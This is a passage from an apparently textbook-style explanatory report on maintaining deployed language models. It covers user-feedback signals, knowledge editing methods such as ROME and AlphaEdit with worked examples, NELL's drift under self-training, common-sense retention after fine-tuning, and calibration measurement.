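Later outcomes can correct for premature praise. Cursor can measure whether an edit stays in the code, and OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But if a developer updates a model every five hours, an outcome that takes a week to arrive reflects a version about 34 updates old. Han and colleagues also found that long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from a model's answers. People may return because they have become dependent on the system, so rewarding return visits can encourage dependence.

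To learn about silent users, a developer can survey a random sample of them. In the example with the hearts, asking 1,000 people about each answer would show that about 80% like the plain one and 60% like the gushing one. But some people won't reply, and those who do may again be unusual. A random sample of 1,000 people would also include only about 20 from a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users, so their reactions would barely affect the average. Reviewers could instead read a random sample of conversations, though this would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Reviewers who know the subject could find false answers that users liked.

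Limiting how much any one account can influence training makes poisoning harder, but a hundred people with one vote each could still cast the hundred hostile votes that had an effect in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. A limit also doesn't stop the system from learning flattery that many honest users enjoy, and it can let other users outvote the one expert who keeps reporting a real error. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it makes sense to investigate a sample of complaints, even if they carry little weight in training.

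## Correcting a single fact

Many complaints from users concern one wrong fact. Suppose Halden Tools, a made-up company, moves its headquarters from Leeds to Bristol, and a language model still answers "Leeds". The operator could wait for the next round of training, or store a note where the model will find it. Another option is knowledge editing, which changes one stored fact without retraining the whole model. It is easy to get the model to answer "Bristol" to one question, but much harder to make the correction hold when people ask in other ways, without affecting anything else the model has learned.

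### Four tests for an edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, list the four properties that researchers usually test. For Halden Tools, the tests might look like this:

| Property | Example question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the model gives the new fact | Where is Halden Tools' headquarters? | Bristol |
| Generalization: paraphrases agree | Which city does Halden Tools run its business from? | Bristol |
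| Locality: unrelated facts stay the same | Where is the headquarters of Marlow Paints, another Leeds firm? | Leeds |
| Portability: consequences follow | Which river flows through the city where Halden Tools has its headquarters? | The Avon |

A locality test can easily miss damage. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that testing randomly chosen facts seldom reveals any, because an edit is most likely to unintentionally change facts about similar subjects. A similar subject, such as Marlow Paints, is therefore a better test than an unrelated fact, such as the date of a battle.

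The consequences of a correction are the hardest part to list. After Halden Tools moves from Leeds to Bristol, its local river is the Avon instead of the Aire, but the company still started in Leeds and was still based there in 2020. Sorting the facts that change from those that don't takes common sense, and an edit that just replaces Leeds with Bristol may lose the company's history.

### ROME

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method by Meng and colleagues, relies on a theory of where an LLM stores facts. Besides attention, each layer of an LLM has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues treat the last matrix $W$ of the feed-forward part as a store of key-value pairs. Multiplying $W$ by a key $k$, a list of numbers that represents the subject of a fact, gives a value $v=Wk$, which carries what the model associates with that subject.

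To find the layers that matter, they gave GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual statements. Scrambling the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points by itself. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, so ROME makes its change there:

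1. To get the key $k_*$, the software runs the model on about 50 short texts that end with "Halden Tools" and averages the signal that enters $W$ at the last token of the name.
2. To get the value $v_*$, it searches for an output that makes the model answer "Bristol". A penalty discourages values that would change what kind of thing the model takes Halden Tools to be.
3. It then writes the pair into the matrix:

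$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

$C$ describes how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible overall. The change has rank one because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

A small example shows where side effects come from. Let keys and values have two numbers each. In a value, the first number is the support for Leeds and the second the support for Bristol. Halden Tools has the key $(1,0)$, Marlow Paints has the key $(0.6,0.8)$, and the matrix is

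$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both keys return $(1,0)$, so the model places both companies in Leeds. We want $(0,1)$ for Halden Tools, a change of $(-1,1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, ROME gives

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Halden Tools now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. Marlow Paints returns $(0.4,0.6)$, so the model now places it in Bristol too. The two keys overlap by $1\times0.6+0\times0.8=0.6$, so Marlow Paints receives 60% of the change. With an overlap of 0.3, it would have returned $(0.7,0.3)$ and the model would still have placed it in Leeds, but a second similar edit could then have moved it most of the way to Bristol.

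Real keys have thousands of numbers, so most pairs should overlap much less. The real $C$ also steers the change away from directions that many keys share. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After single edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, it preferred the true answer 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after. When ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was used instead, it did so 40.4% of the time.

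### Missing consequences

A ROME edit works in only one direction. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Similarly, someone who asks our edited model for toolmakers in Bristol may not hear about Halden Tools, because the new value is stored under the company's key and the question doesn't contain the company's name.

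In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test such consequences. They found that editing methods often failed to update related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. This makes sense, because a model given the sentence "Halden Tools has moved to Bristol" can combine it with what it has already learned about Bristol.

### AlphaEdit and damage from successive edits

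Each edit may do little harm alone, but a deployed model needs one correction after another, and the side effects can add up. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes restricting each change in the model's weights to directions that its other knowledge doesn't depend on.

They collect the keys of facts worth preserving, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then compute a projection $P$ for which $PK_0=0$. If the planned change is $\Delta$, the software adds $\Delta P$ instead, and

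$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0,$$

so the preserved keys return the same values as before. A further term in the calculation protects facts from earlier edits.

In the small example, we can protect Marlow Paints by letting the edit act only along $(0.8,-0.6)$, the direction at right angles to its key. Leaving out AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, the result is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.25\\1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

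Halden Tools returns $(0,1)$ and Marlow Paints still returns $(1,0)$, but the change to the matrix is 25% larger than ROME's. An unprotected third company with the key $(0.8,-0.6)$ would receive 125% of the change made to Halden Tools' output, compared with 80% under ROME.

The protection is also only approximate in a real model, because the preserved keys use almost every direction at least a little. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if those keys use it very little.

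The table shows their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights after 2,000 successive edits from CounterFact. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can write many facts at once.

| | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

These scores are based on which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%. The models edited with ROME and MEMIT are not far above that. On zsRE, another set of questions, accuracy on the edited facts was 37.0% before editing, 2.0% after editing with ROME, and 94.5% after editing with AlphaEdit.

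AlphaEdit is clearly better here, but its score for similar subjects still fell by more than 21 points, probably in part because the projection can protect only knowledge that resembles the sampled facts. The size of AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model. On the older GPT-J, MEMIT still got 98.6% of the new CounterFact answers correct after the same number of edits.

### Retesting under realistic conditions

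Yang and colleagues suspected the usual tests were too easy. They took 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections and tried to correct the ones a model got wrong. Six editing methods averaged a 38.5% success rate on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, compared with about 96% reported in earlier work.

| Method | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 61.1% |
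| ROME | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the change) | 33.3% |
| WISE (added memory module) | 21.6% |
| GRACE (added memory module) | 1.2% |

The new questions explain only a little of the drop, because scores also fell sharply on the old collections when Yang and colleagues changed the way of testing. They found four faults in the usual procedure, which are easy to see with Halden Tools:

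- The test repeats the exact wording of the edit. Real users put other text around a question. Adding such context to the prompt lowered GRACE's score on Llama 3 from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with the other three faults left in place.
- The software supplies the correct words as the model goes along, a practice called teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Temple Quay, Bristol" and the model starts with "Park", the test puts "Temple" in its place before asking for the next word. A real user would get whatever followed "Park".
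- The software cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. "Bristol, Leeds, Leeds" then counts as "Bristol".
- An answer earns credit for each word that matches, so "Temple Quay, Leeds" counts as mostly right.

The second and third faults inflated the scores most. GRACE and WISE did so badly mainly because their models gave the right answer and then added wrong information.

Making many edits is harder than making one. When Yang and colleagues applied edits one after another, average success fell to about 10% after only 1,000 edits, a total that an operator making 20 corrections a day would reach in 50 days. They tested six methods but not AlphaEdit, which may well keep working over more edits. However, the AlphaEdit scores in the table above come from comparing the probabilities of two given answers, and would probably be lower if the model had to write its answers freely.

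A general-purpose model would also need far more than 1,000 corrections. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of more than 500,000 questions and answers built from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The benchmark can grow automatically as Wikidata changes. The paper uses it to compare knowledge editing with retrieval from an external database and with continued fine-tuning. These are the right comparisons because an operator can already use either one without an editing method.

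### Editing common-sense judgements

A fact about Halden Tools has an obvious key, the company's name, but the knowledge behind a judgement such as "a full cup spills if it tilts" might be tied to the cup, the tilting or the spilling. MEMIT-CSK, a 2023 adaptation of MEMIT, therefore tries edits at the subject, verb or object of a sentence. In the reported experiments, it corrected GPT-2 models' judgements of whether everyday statements are plausible better than fine-tuning did.

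*CounterMoral* (2026) applies editing methods to moral judgements, again mostly in GPT-2 XL. For ROME, it takes the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. But the same action can be right in one situation and wrong in another, so storing one new value for each action may be too crude.

Some spillover is desirable when the correction concerns common sense, as in the household robot's lesson about the porcelain cup. Editing methods treat nearly all spillover as damage, and AlphaEdit is designed to prevent it. An operator would have to test a common-sense edit in many new situations, because a short list of paraphrases would not cover them.

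### Can GPT-6 Astra edit weights usefully?

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT ran the experiment that Hindustan Times described, in which GPT-6 Astra repaired a smaller model. They call this ability weight-space programming. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, tended to get stuck in loops on maths problems until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced this to one direction in the model's internal signals and changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total). The model's score on the MATH-500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which replicates the study with Claude, repeats these figures.

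Independent researchers have since run the edited model, which is public. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that Astra's edit rarely ended the loops when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but did so more often at the original limit of about 32,000. The paper also presents a different repair of 4,096 weights, which ordinary gradient descent found in nine minutes on one graphics processor.

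Skianis and Likas (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave Astra and three other leading models, the editors, access to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 examples of a task such as naming a country's capital. The editors could run the small model up to 50 times but could not train it. Over six tasks, Astra's edits reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for training a LoRA module on the 16 examples. This comparison favors the editors because they had already learned the capitals and wrote further examples for themselves. When Astra could use only the 16 examples, it averaged 81.0%, while the training methods reached 86.5% to 88.2%.

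The edits were also brittle. Many work like a ROME edit keyed to the prompt's format instead of a name. When questions came in another format, accuracy fell to 13% for the edits by Claude Fable 5.1, while the original model with the examples in its prompt kept 89%. Telling the editors in advance that four wordings would count toward the score raised the average over those wordings from 32% to 78%, but the typical edit then changed about 8.7 million weights.

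So Astra can make useful changes to small models, but in these experiments it removed a fault or switched on a task rather than replacing one fact with another. The capitals were already in the unedited Qwen model, which named 97% of them correctly when its prompt included examples. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the editor understood the weights, because it may have found the change by search, as Ahmed (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, and it mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of animal and vehicle pictures. He did not test Astra or any editing.

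### A note or an edit

To correct the location of Halden Tools' headquarters, a note in external memory is better than an edit to the model's weights in most products. A note such as "Halden Tools moved its headquarters from Leeds to Bristol in March 2026" preserves the history, which an edit may lose. The model can work out consequences from the note, and the note doesn't affect answers about Marlow Paints when nobody mentions Halden Tools.

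A note filed only under the company's name may not help a user who asks which toolmakers have offices in Bristol, so the operator should also index it under both cities. If the model ignores the note, a clearer one that marks the old answer as out of date is worth trying before anyone changes the weights.

Editing the weights makes more sense when the model has to work without a database, such as on a small offline device, or when other people will run it with software the operator doesn't control. It can also save tokens if nearly every conversation needs the fact. Applying many corrections together to a saved copy of the original model is probably safer than making them one after another.

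The operator should save every edit separately. A ROME edit consists of only two lists of numbers, and subtracting their product from the matrix removes it. Without that record, the edit may still be traceable. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that an edit's rank-one form can reveal which layer it changed. But the software calculated any later edits with the earlier one in place, so after removing it, the operator also has to retest the facts those later edits changed.

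## Acquiring common-sense knowledge and keeping it through updates

An operator who corrects the location of Halden Tools can list most of the questions whose answers should change, but nobody has such a list for common sense. People also seldom state common-sense knowledge, so a system has to learn most of it from indirect evidence.

### Defaults with exceptions

Few people bother to write that a wet towel is heavier than a dry one. Their writing also gives a distorted picture of what is normal. For example, writers mention black sheep far more often than the actual number of black sheep would suggest, because white sheep don't seem worth mentioning.

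Common sense also has an awkward logical form. "Squares have four sides" is true of every square, but "birds fly" is only a default, a conclusion that holds until something more specific overrides it. We could try to write it as

$$\text{bird}(x)\wedge\neg\text{exception}(x)\Rightarrow\text{flies}(x)$$

and then list the exceptions: penguins, ostriches, chicks, birds with a broken wing, birds in a small box. The list never ends, yet someone who hears of an unfamiliar bird assumes that it flies without checking any of it. Learning more can also remove a conclusion, which doesn't happen in ordinary logic. If Pip is a bird, we expect Pip to fly, and if we then hear that Pip is a penguin, we stop expecting it.

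Different kinds of common sense change at different speeds, which matters for a system that receives updates:

- Physical common sense covers objects and forces. A full cup spills when it tilts, and will go on doing so for the life of any deployed system, so an update that changes this is almost certainly a fault.
- Social common sense covers what people want, feel and expect of each other. Someone who receives a present they already own may pretend to be pleased. Such knowledge varies from place to place and changes slowly.
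- Practical common sense covers how people get ordinary things done, such as checking the opening hours before a long trip to a shop. It can change within a few years, as it did when many people stopped carrying cash.

### Entering it by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense. His staff entered everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic, which software can combine to reach new conclusions. Cyc keeps statements in separate contexts, so the statement that vampires exist can hold in a context about fiction without holding in one about medicine. After decades of work, Cyc contained millions of statements.

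Cyc is easy to correct because a person can find a wrong statement, read it and change it. But writing the statements takes an enormous amount of skilled labour, and a robot can use a statement about cups only after something has translated the scene in front of it into Cyc's vocabulary.

ConceptNet, which grew out of an MIT project, cost less to build. Volunteers typed everyday facts as ordinary sentences, and software turned these into links between phrases, such as "oven, used for, baking". ATOMIC, a collection from 2019, focuses on events and people. Crowd workers completed if-then statements, such as "if X compliments Y, Y will probably return the compliment".

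Any such collection leaves out most of the situations a system will meet. COMET, also from 2019, is a language model trained on ATOMIC and ConceptNet to write plausible new entries for events that neither contains. This greatly improves coverage but makes correction harder, because deleting a bad entry from ATOMIC doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it.

### Reading the web without stopping

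In January 2010, a group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program designed to extract facts from the web every day and to get better at extracting them. Most of what it learned was encyclopaedic, such as which city is in which state, but some was everyday knowledge, such as that soccer uses balls. NELL trained itself on its own earlier conclusions for years, so its records show how mistakes build up in such a system.

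Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, gave NELL 123 categories (such as city, emotion and baked good), 55 relations between things, and 10 to 15 examples of each. Starting from so little risks semantic drift, in which early mistakes lead to later ones. Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Never Ending Learning*, illustrate this with cities. From Paris, Pittsburgh and Seattle, a program learns that cities follow the words "live in". It then finds the phrase "live in denial" and adds denial to its list of cities. Denial also follows "traits such as", so the program starts looking for cities after those words and finds anxiety and selfishness.

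NELL's defence was to have several components learn the same categories from different evidence:

1. One learns phrases that surround a kind of word, such as "mayor of X".
2. One finds lists and tables on web pages that contain known examples, and takes the other entries as candidates.
3. One looks at the form of a name. For instance, names that end in "peak" are probably mountains.
4. One looks for rules among the facts already stored, such as that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball. A person approves or rejects these rules.

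Another program, the Knowledge Integrator, selects which candidates become beliefs. It accepts a candidate if one component gives it a probability above 0.9, or if several components propose it with less confidence. For the first two components, the probability is $1-0.5^c$, where $c$ is the number of phrases or page layouts that produced the candidate. Three phrases give only 0.875, so a candidate needs four (0.94) to be accepted on one component's evidence alone. The integrator also rejects a candidate that already belongs to an incompatible category, so once NELL has stored denial as an emotion, it can't accept denial as a city.

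The design works best if the components make independent mistakes. If two such components each accept 10% of wrong candidates, both will accept only 1% of them. In an early test with 44 categories, Mitchell and colleagues found that 41% of extracted facts were true when the system used phrases alone, 59% when it used lists and tables alone, and 90% when the two were coupled.

In its first 67 days, NELL completed 66 rounds of reading and retraining and accepted 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues had people judge 100 beliefs from each third of the run. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

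| Rounds | Beliefs added | Precision | Wrong beliefs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

With samples of 100, the last precision figure could be off by about ten points either way, but the decline is too large to be due to chance. Part of the decline occurred because the easiest facts came first, and the later ones needed a better reader to reach the same precision.

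NELL's learning also introduced errors. It listed "cookies" as a baked good, so it learned from pages about web browsers that names of baked goods appear before the phrase "are enabled in". That phrase then produced the candidate "persistent cookies". The component that checks the form of names also supported the candidate because it ends in "cookies", so NELL accepted a kind of browser file as a baked good. Both components had relied on the same earlier example, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

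Precision also varied widely between categories. All the sampled beliefs about record labels were correct throughout the run. For card games, precision fell from 40% to 20% to 0% over successive thirds of the run, while the number of new beliefs rose to 2,472 in the last third. Spam from online casinos was the main cause, and one supposed card game was "deposit casino bonuses free online list". This first version never withdrew a belief it had accepted.

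### What a little human correction did

Carlson and colleagues suggested that 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day might keep NELL on track. From round 100, when NELL had 182 categories and relations, the team began checking every tenth round, spending five minutes on each category or relation. About three quarters of them needed little or no correction and had an estimated precision of at least 90%.

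The other 45 needed major correction. The emotion category, for example, drifted far from its sensible start with shame, guilt and regret. Its latest additions included "policy relevance" and "split personality", and NELL had learned to look for emotions after "browser with JavaScript". The team's quick remedy for a bad category was to delete everything NELL had extracted after a certain round and label some wrong examples so that it would learn to avoid them.

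Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL* describes this work as a few minutes every two weeks. Five minutes for each of 182 categories and relations would total about 15 hours. Limiting the work to the 45 bad ones would take under four hours, but someone would have to know in advance which they were.

By October 2010 NELL held about 440,000 beliefs. A chart by Mitchell and colleagues gives their precision as 90%, 75%, 71% and 87%. If these figures are in chronological order, as seems likely, precision recovered by 16 percentage points after the checks began. Deleting wrong beliefs raises precision even if NELL reads no better, so the recovery doesn't prove that its reading improved. Removing bad training examples should also have helped it read, however.

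Deleting everything after a certain round also throws away correct lessons, as resetting a model's weights does. NELL could relearn them because it could reread the web pages, but a correction that a person gave only once may be lost permanently.

People's common sense was particularly useful for checking the rules. After 120 rounds, reviewers had accepted 486 of 565. One rule they rejected was that every basketball team plays in the NBA. NELL's stored facts included 35 examples that supported this rule and none that contradicted it, presumably because the web pages it read were mostly about famous teams. Anyone who has seen a school basketball team knows the rule is wrong, but more checking against the same facts wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

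NELL kept running for years, and later versions could withdraw beliefs. By July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, only 3% of them with high confidence. Tens of thousands of human corrections had helped make its highest-confidence beliefs more accurate.

### Text, video and action

Large language models acquire common sense as a by-product of predicting text. A model can better predict what follows "She dropped the glass on the tiles and" if it represents, in some form, what happens to dropped glass. Learning this way gives far wider coverage than Cyc or NELL without anyone writing rules. But the model has no entry for glass that a person could read or protect, and any later training can change what it predicts about glass.

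DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018, funded two approaches. One learned from text on the web. The other tried to build systems that learn what infants learn in their first 18 months about objects, places and other people. Infants learn this without reading, so these systems had to learn it from what they see and do.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a later example of learning by watching. It trained on a huge collection of internet video by predicting hidden parts of a scene. It makes these predictions in its own compressed representation instead of pixel by pixel, so it doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree. Its developers then trained a version on a few dozen hours of robot recordings to predict the results of an arm's movements and plan how to pick up an object. This gives the model useful but limited common sense about the physical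 world, which wouldn't help it judge whether a remark will hurt someone's feelings.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that a system needs to learn from both observation and action, and to keep learning after release. They call learning from observation System A. It scales well to large datasets and finds useful abstractions, but it has trouble distinguishing causation from correlation. A system that only watches streets will see umbrellas and puddles together, and may have no way to tell that opening an umbrella doesn't wet the road.

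System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. This can separate cause from coincidence, but it takes a great many attempts and a clear measure of success. For example, a robot that learned about porcelain only in this way would have to break many pieces. Dupoux and colleagues want System A to supply compact descriptions of the world and predictions of what an action will do, so that System B has fewer possibilities to try.

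One of their examples from child development shows that people can also lose abilities as they learn. Infants of 6 months can tell one monkey's face from another, but by 9 months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability. The loss matters little to an infant, but a developer who specialises a model on insurance claims would want to know what the model is losing.

A third part, System M, would decide when to watch, when to act and which data to learn from. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, System M would monitor prediction errors, uncertainty and performance. It would stay fixed while the system learns, and a slower process modelled on evolution would improve it over millions of simulated lifetimes. This would need simulators that run faster than real time and include realistic physics and social life.

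The proposal is a research plan, so we don't yet know whether such a system would keep its common sense through years of use. A fixed System M would at least give testers one part that doesn't change between tests. But choosing what a model learns from is one of the main ways people control it today. If System M takes over that choice, people will have fewer chances to notice bad data before the system learns from it. NELL's casino spam is a warning, since NELL also chose its own training examples.

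### What fine-tuning does to common sense

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2023), Yun Luo and colleagues found that continued fine-tuning generally harmed the knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension of models with 1 to 7 billion weights, with larger losses in the larger models. Training on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks from the same year, left a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model with almost none of its ability to solve simple maths problems. These models are long out of date, and Joshi and colleagues list Luo's study among those that used one fixed training recipe, so it doesn't show what gentler settings would have done.

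The retention study by Joshi and colleagues includes two popular tests of common sense. HellaSwag describes an everyday situation and offers four ways it might continue. WinoGrande gives a sentence with a gap, such as "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too big", and two words that could fill it. TruthfulQA, another multiple-choice test, covers common misconceptions. The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

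| | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 62.0% | 71.0% | 47.9% | 73.3% |
| After chemistry | 61.4% | 72.7% | 45.4% | 64.2% |
| After tool use | 60.5% | 72.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% |
| After the bar exam | 60.9% | 71.2% | 39.3% | 50.4% |
| After tool use, aggressive settings | 58.3% | 73.3% | 36.1% | 40.1% |

The aggressive training nearly halved the score for following instructions, but the HellaSwag score fell by less than four points and the WinoGrande score rose slightly. The 14-billion-weight model shows the same pattern after training on the bar exam. Its HellaSwag score went from 65.6% to 65.9%, while its mathematics score fell from 76.2% to 56.6%.

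This is mildly good news. The models hadn't reached the top of either scale, so a loss could easily have shown up. The result also fits the study's finding that most of the damage was to tasks where the model has to write its own answer.

TruthfulQA complicates that explanation, because it also has fixed choices but its score fell by almost 9 points after the bar exam and almost 12 after the aggressive training. This may be because its wrong answers are things people often say, so a small change in how the model ranks the answers is enough to make it choose them. A steady HellaSwag score therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of a model's everyday knowledge is intact.

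### What the benchmarks miss

Software wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many questions contain clumsy grammar or have more than one reasonable answer. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov et al., 2025) found that models usually picked the same ending even when filler text replaced the description of the situation. A model can therefore keep much of its score by choosing endings that sound natural, even if it has lost its knowledge of the world.

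Leading models had also reached roughly human scores on HellaSwag by 2023. The test can still reveal large losses of common-sense knowledge in such a model, but a high score is no longer much help in comparing it with other models.

Guessing hides some losses. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of WinoGrande's questions and guesses between the two words on the rest, its score is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{2}.$$

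A score of 71% then corresponds to knowing 42% of the answers, and each one-point drop in the score corresponds to a two-point drop in the percentage of answers known. With the 967 questions Joshi and colleagues used, a change of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

Multiple-choice scores can also stay the same while a model's behaviour changes. In HellaSwag, software compares the probabilities the model gives to four endings and counts the highest as its answer. If "the glass shatters" is eight times as probable as any other ending before an update and only slightly more probable afterwards, the score doesn't change. But the model will now choose other endings much more often when it writes its own text.

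The test also doesn't require the model to bring up a fact by itself. A household robot might correctly choose "the glass shatters" from a list and still pack the glasses underneath the books, because nobody mentioned breaking when asking it to pack a box. Operators care about how the robot packs, so they have to test that too.

Video tests avoid some of these problems. IntPhys 2, which Meta released alongside V-JEPA 2, tests whether a model can tell if the events in short simulated clips could happen in the real world. Most models at the time did little better than chance, while people got nearly everything right. Newer models may well do better, and the test covers only physical common sense.

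A public test also loses value once its questions get into training data. An operator checking whether a correction has disturbed a system's defaults will learn more from new questions written around that correction.

### A shop that closes on Fridays

Suppose an assistant in an English town plans errands for its users. It sends a user to Hadley's, a bakery, on a Friday, and the user replies, "Hadley's closes on Fridays." The assistant should remember this about Hadley's and keep assuming that other shops are open on Fridays.

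We can estimate how much the correction should change the default. Suppose the assistant's experience amounts to 1,000 shops, 50 of which close on Fridays, so it gives any new shop a 5% chance of closing that day. Adding Hadley's makes that 51 out of 1,001, or 5.1%, so the general belief should hardly change.

Suppose the developer trains the model on 200 paraphrases of the correction, as fact-training methods often do. If the learner treated each paraphrase as a separate shop, it would count 250 closed shops out of 1,200, and its estimate for a new shop would rise to 21%. Gradient descent doesn't count examples this way, but repeating one fact can have a similar effect, since none of the 200 sentences shows that other shops are open.

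A short set of questions can detect this. The examples below cover four groups.

| Group | Question or request | Good answer | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected case | Is Hadley's open this Friday? | No | The correction has not lasted |
| Corrected case | Plan my Friday: post office, Hadley's, chemist | Moves Hadley's to another day | The system can repeat the correction but doesn't use it |
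| Near case | Is Hadley's open on Thursday? | Probably | The correction has spread to other days |
| Near case | Is the other bakery on that street open on Friday? | Probably, but check | It has spread to similar shops |
| Default | A shoe shop has opened in town. Can I go on Friday morning? | Probably | The system has lost the default |
| Known exception | Christmas Day is a Friday. Will the shoe shop be open? | Probably not | The system applies the default too rigidly |
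| Known exception | Can I visit a kosher butcher late on Friday evening? | Probably not, because of the Sabbath | It has lost an exception it used to handle |

The second bakery is a deliberately difficult case. If it has the same owner as Hadley's, the correction is some evidence that it closes on Fridays too, and a good answer would say so. The system should be less sure about this bakery than about the shoe shop.

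Each group needs its own minimum score because an overall score would be misleading. Suppose the full set has 20 questions, five in each group, and both near cases and defaults call for "open". A system that ignored the correction could still get 15 right, or 75%. A system that had concluded that every shop is always closed would get 10 right, including all five questions about Hadley's, so an operator who asked only about Hadley's would find no errors.

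The operator should also ask the same questions before the correction, repeating each several times because a language model's answers vary. Answers about the shoe shop and the butcher should stay much the same. It also helps to repeat the questions after later updates and to keep them out of the training data.

If the default has weakened, the training data needs examples of ordinary shops that open on Fridays, not more sentences about Hadley's. The robot that learned to grip everything loosely needed examples of steel mugs for the same reason. For a single bakery, though, a note is the better choice, as it was for Halden Tools. The operator should run the same questions with the note in place, because a model can also apply a note too widely.

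## Keeping stated confidence accurate after each update

An assistant that answers "probably, but check" to a question about a bakery is helpful only if it hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. An update can make its hedging less reliable without changing how many answers it gets right, so an accuracy test won't detect the problem.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions before and after an update and states its confidence each time.

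| | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 100 | 95 | 95% | 0 |
| Before | 75% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0 |
| Before | 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| After | 95% | 160 | 140 | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| After | 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 points |

The model gets 160 answers right both times. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures what has changed. Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, give the usual formula, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

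$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The error rises from zero before the update to $0.8\times7.5+0.2\times20=10$ points, or 0.10, afterwards.

If a reviewer checks every answer with a confidence below 80%, they check 100 answers before the update and miss 5 mistakes. After the update, they check only 40 and miss 20, so four times as many mistakes reach users even though the system's accuracy is unchanged.

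A low expected calibration error (ECE) isn't enough by itself. A model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check.

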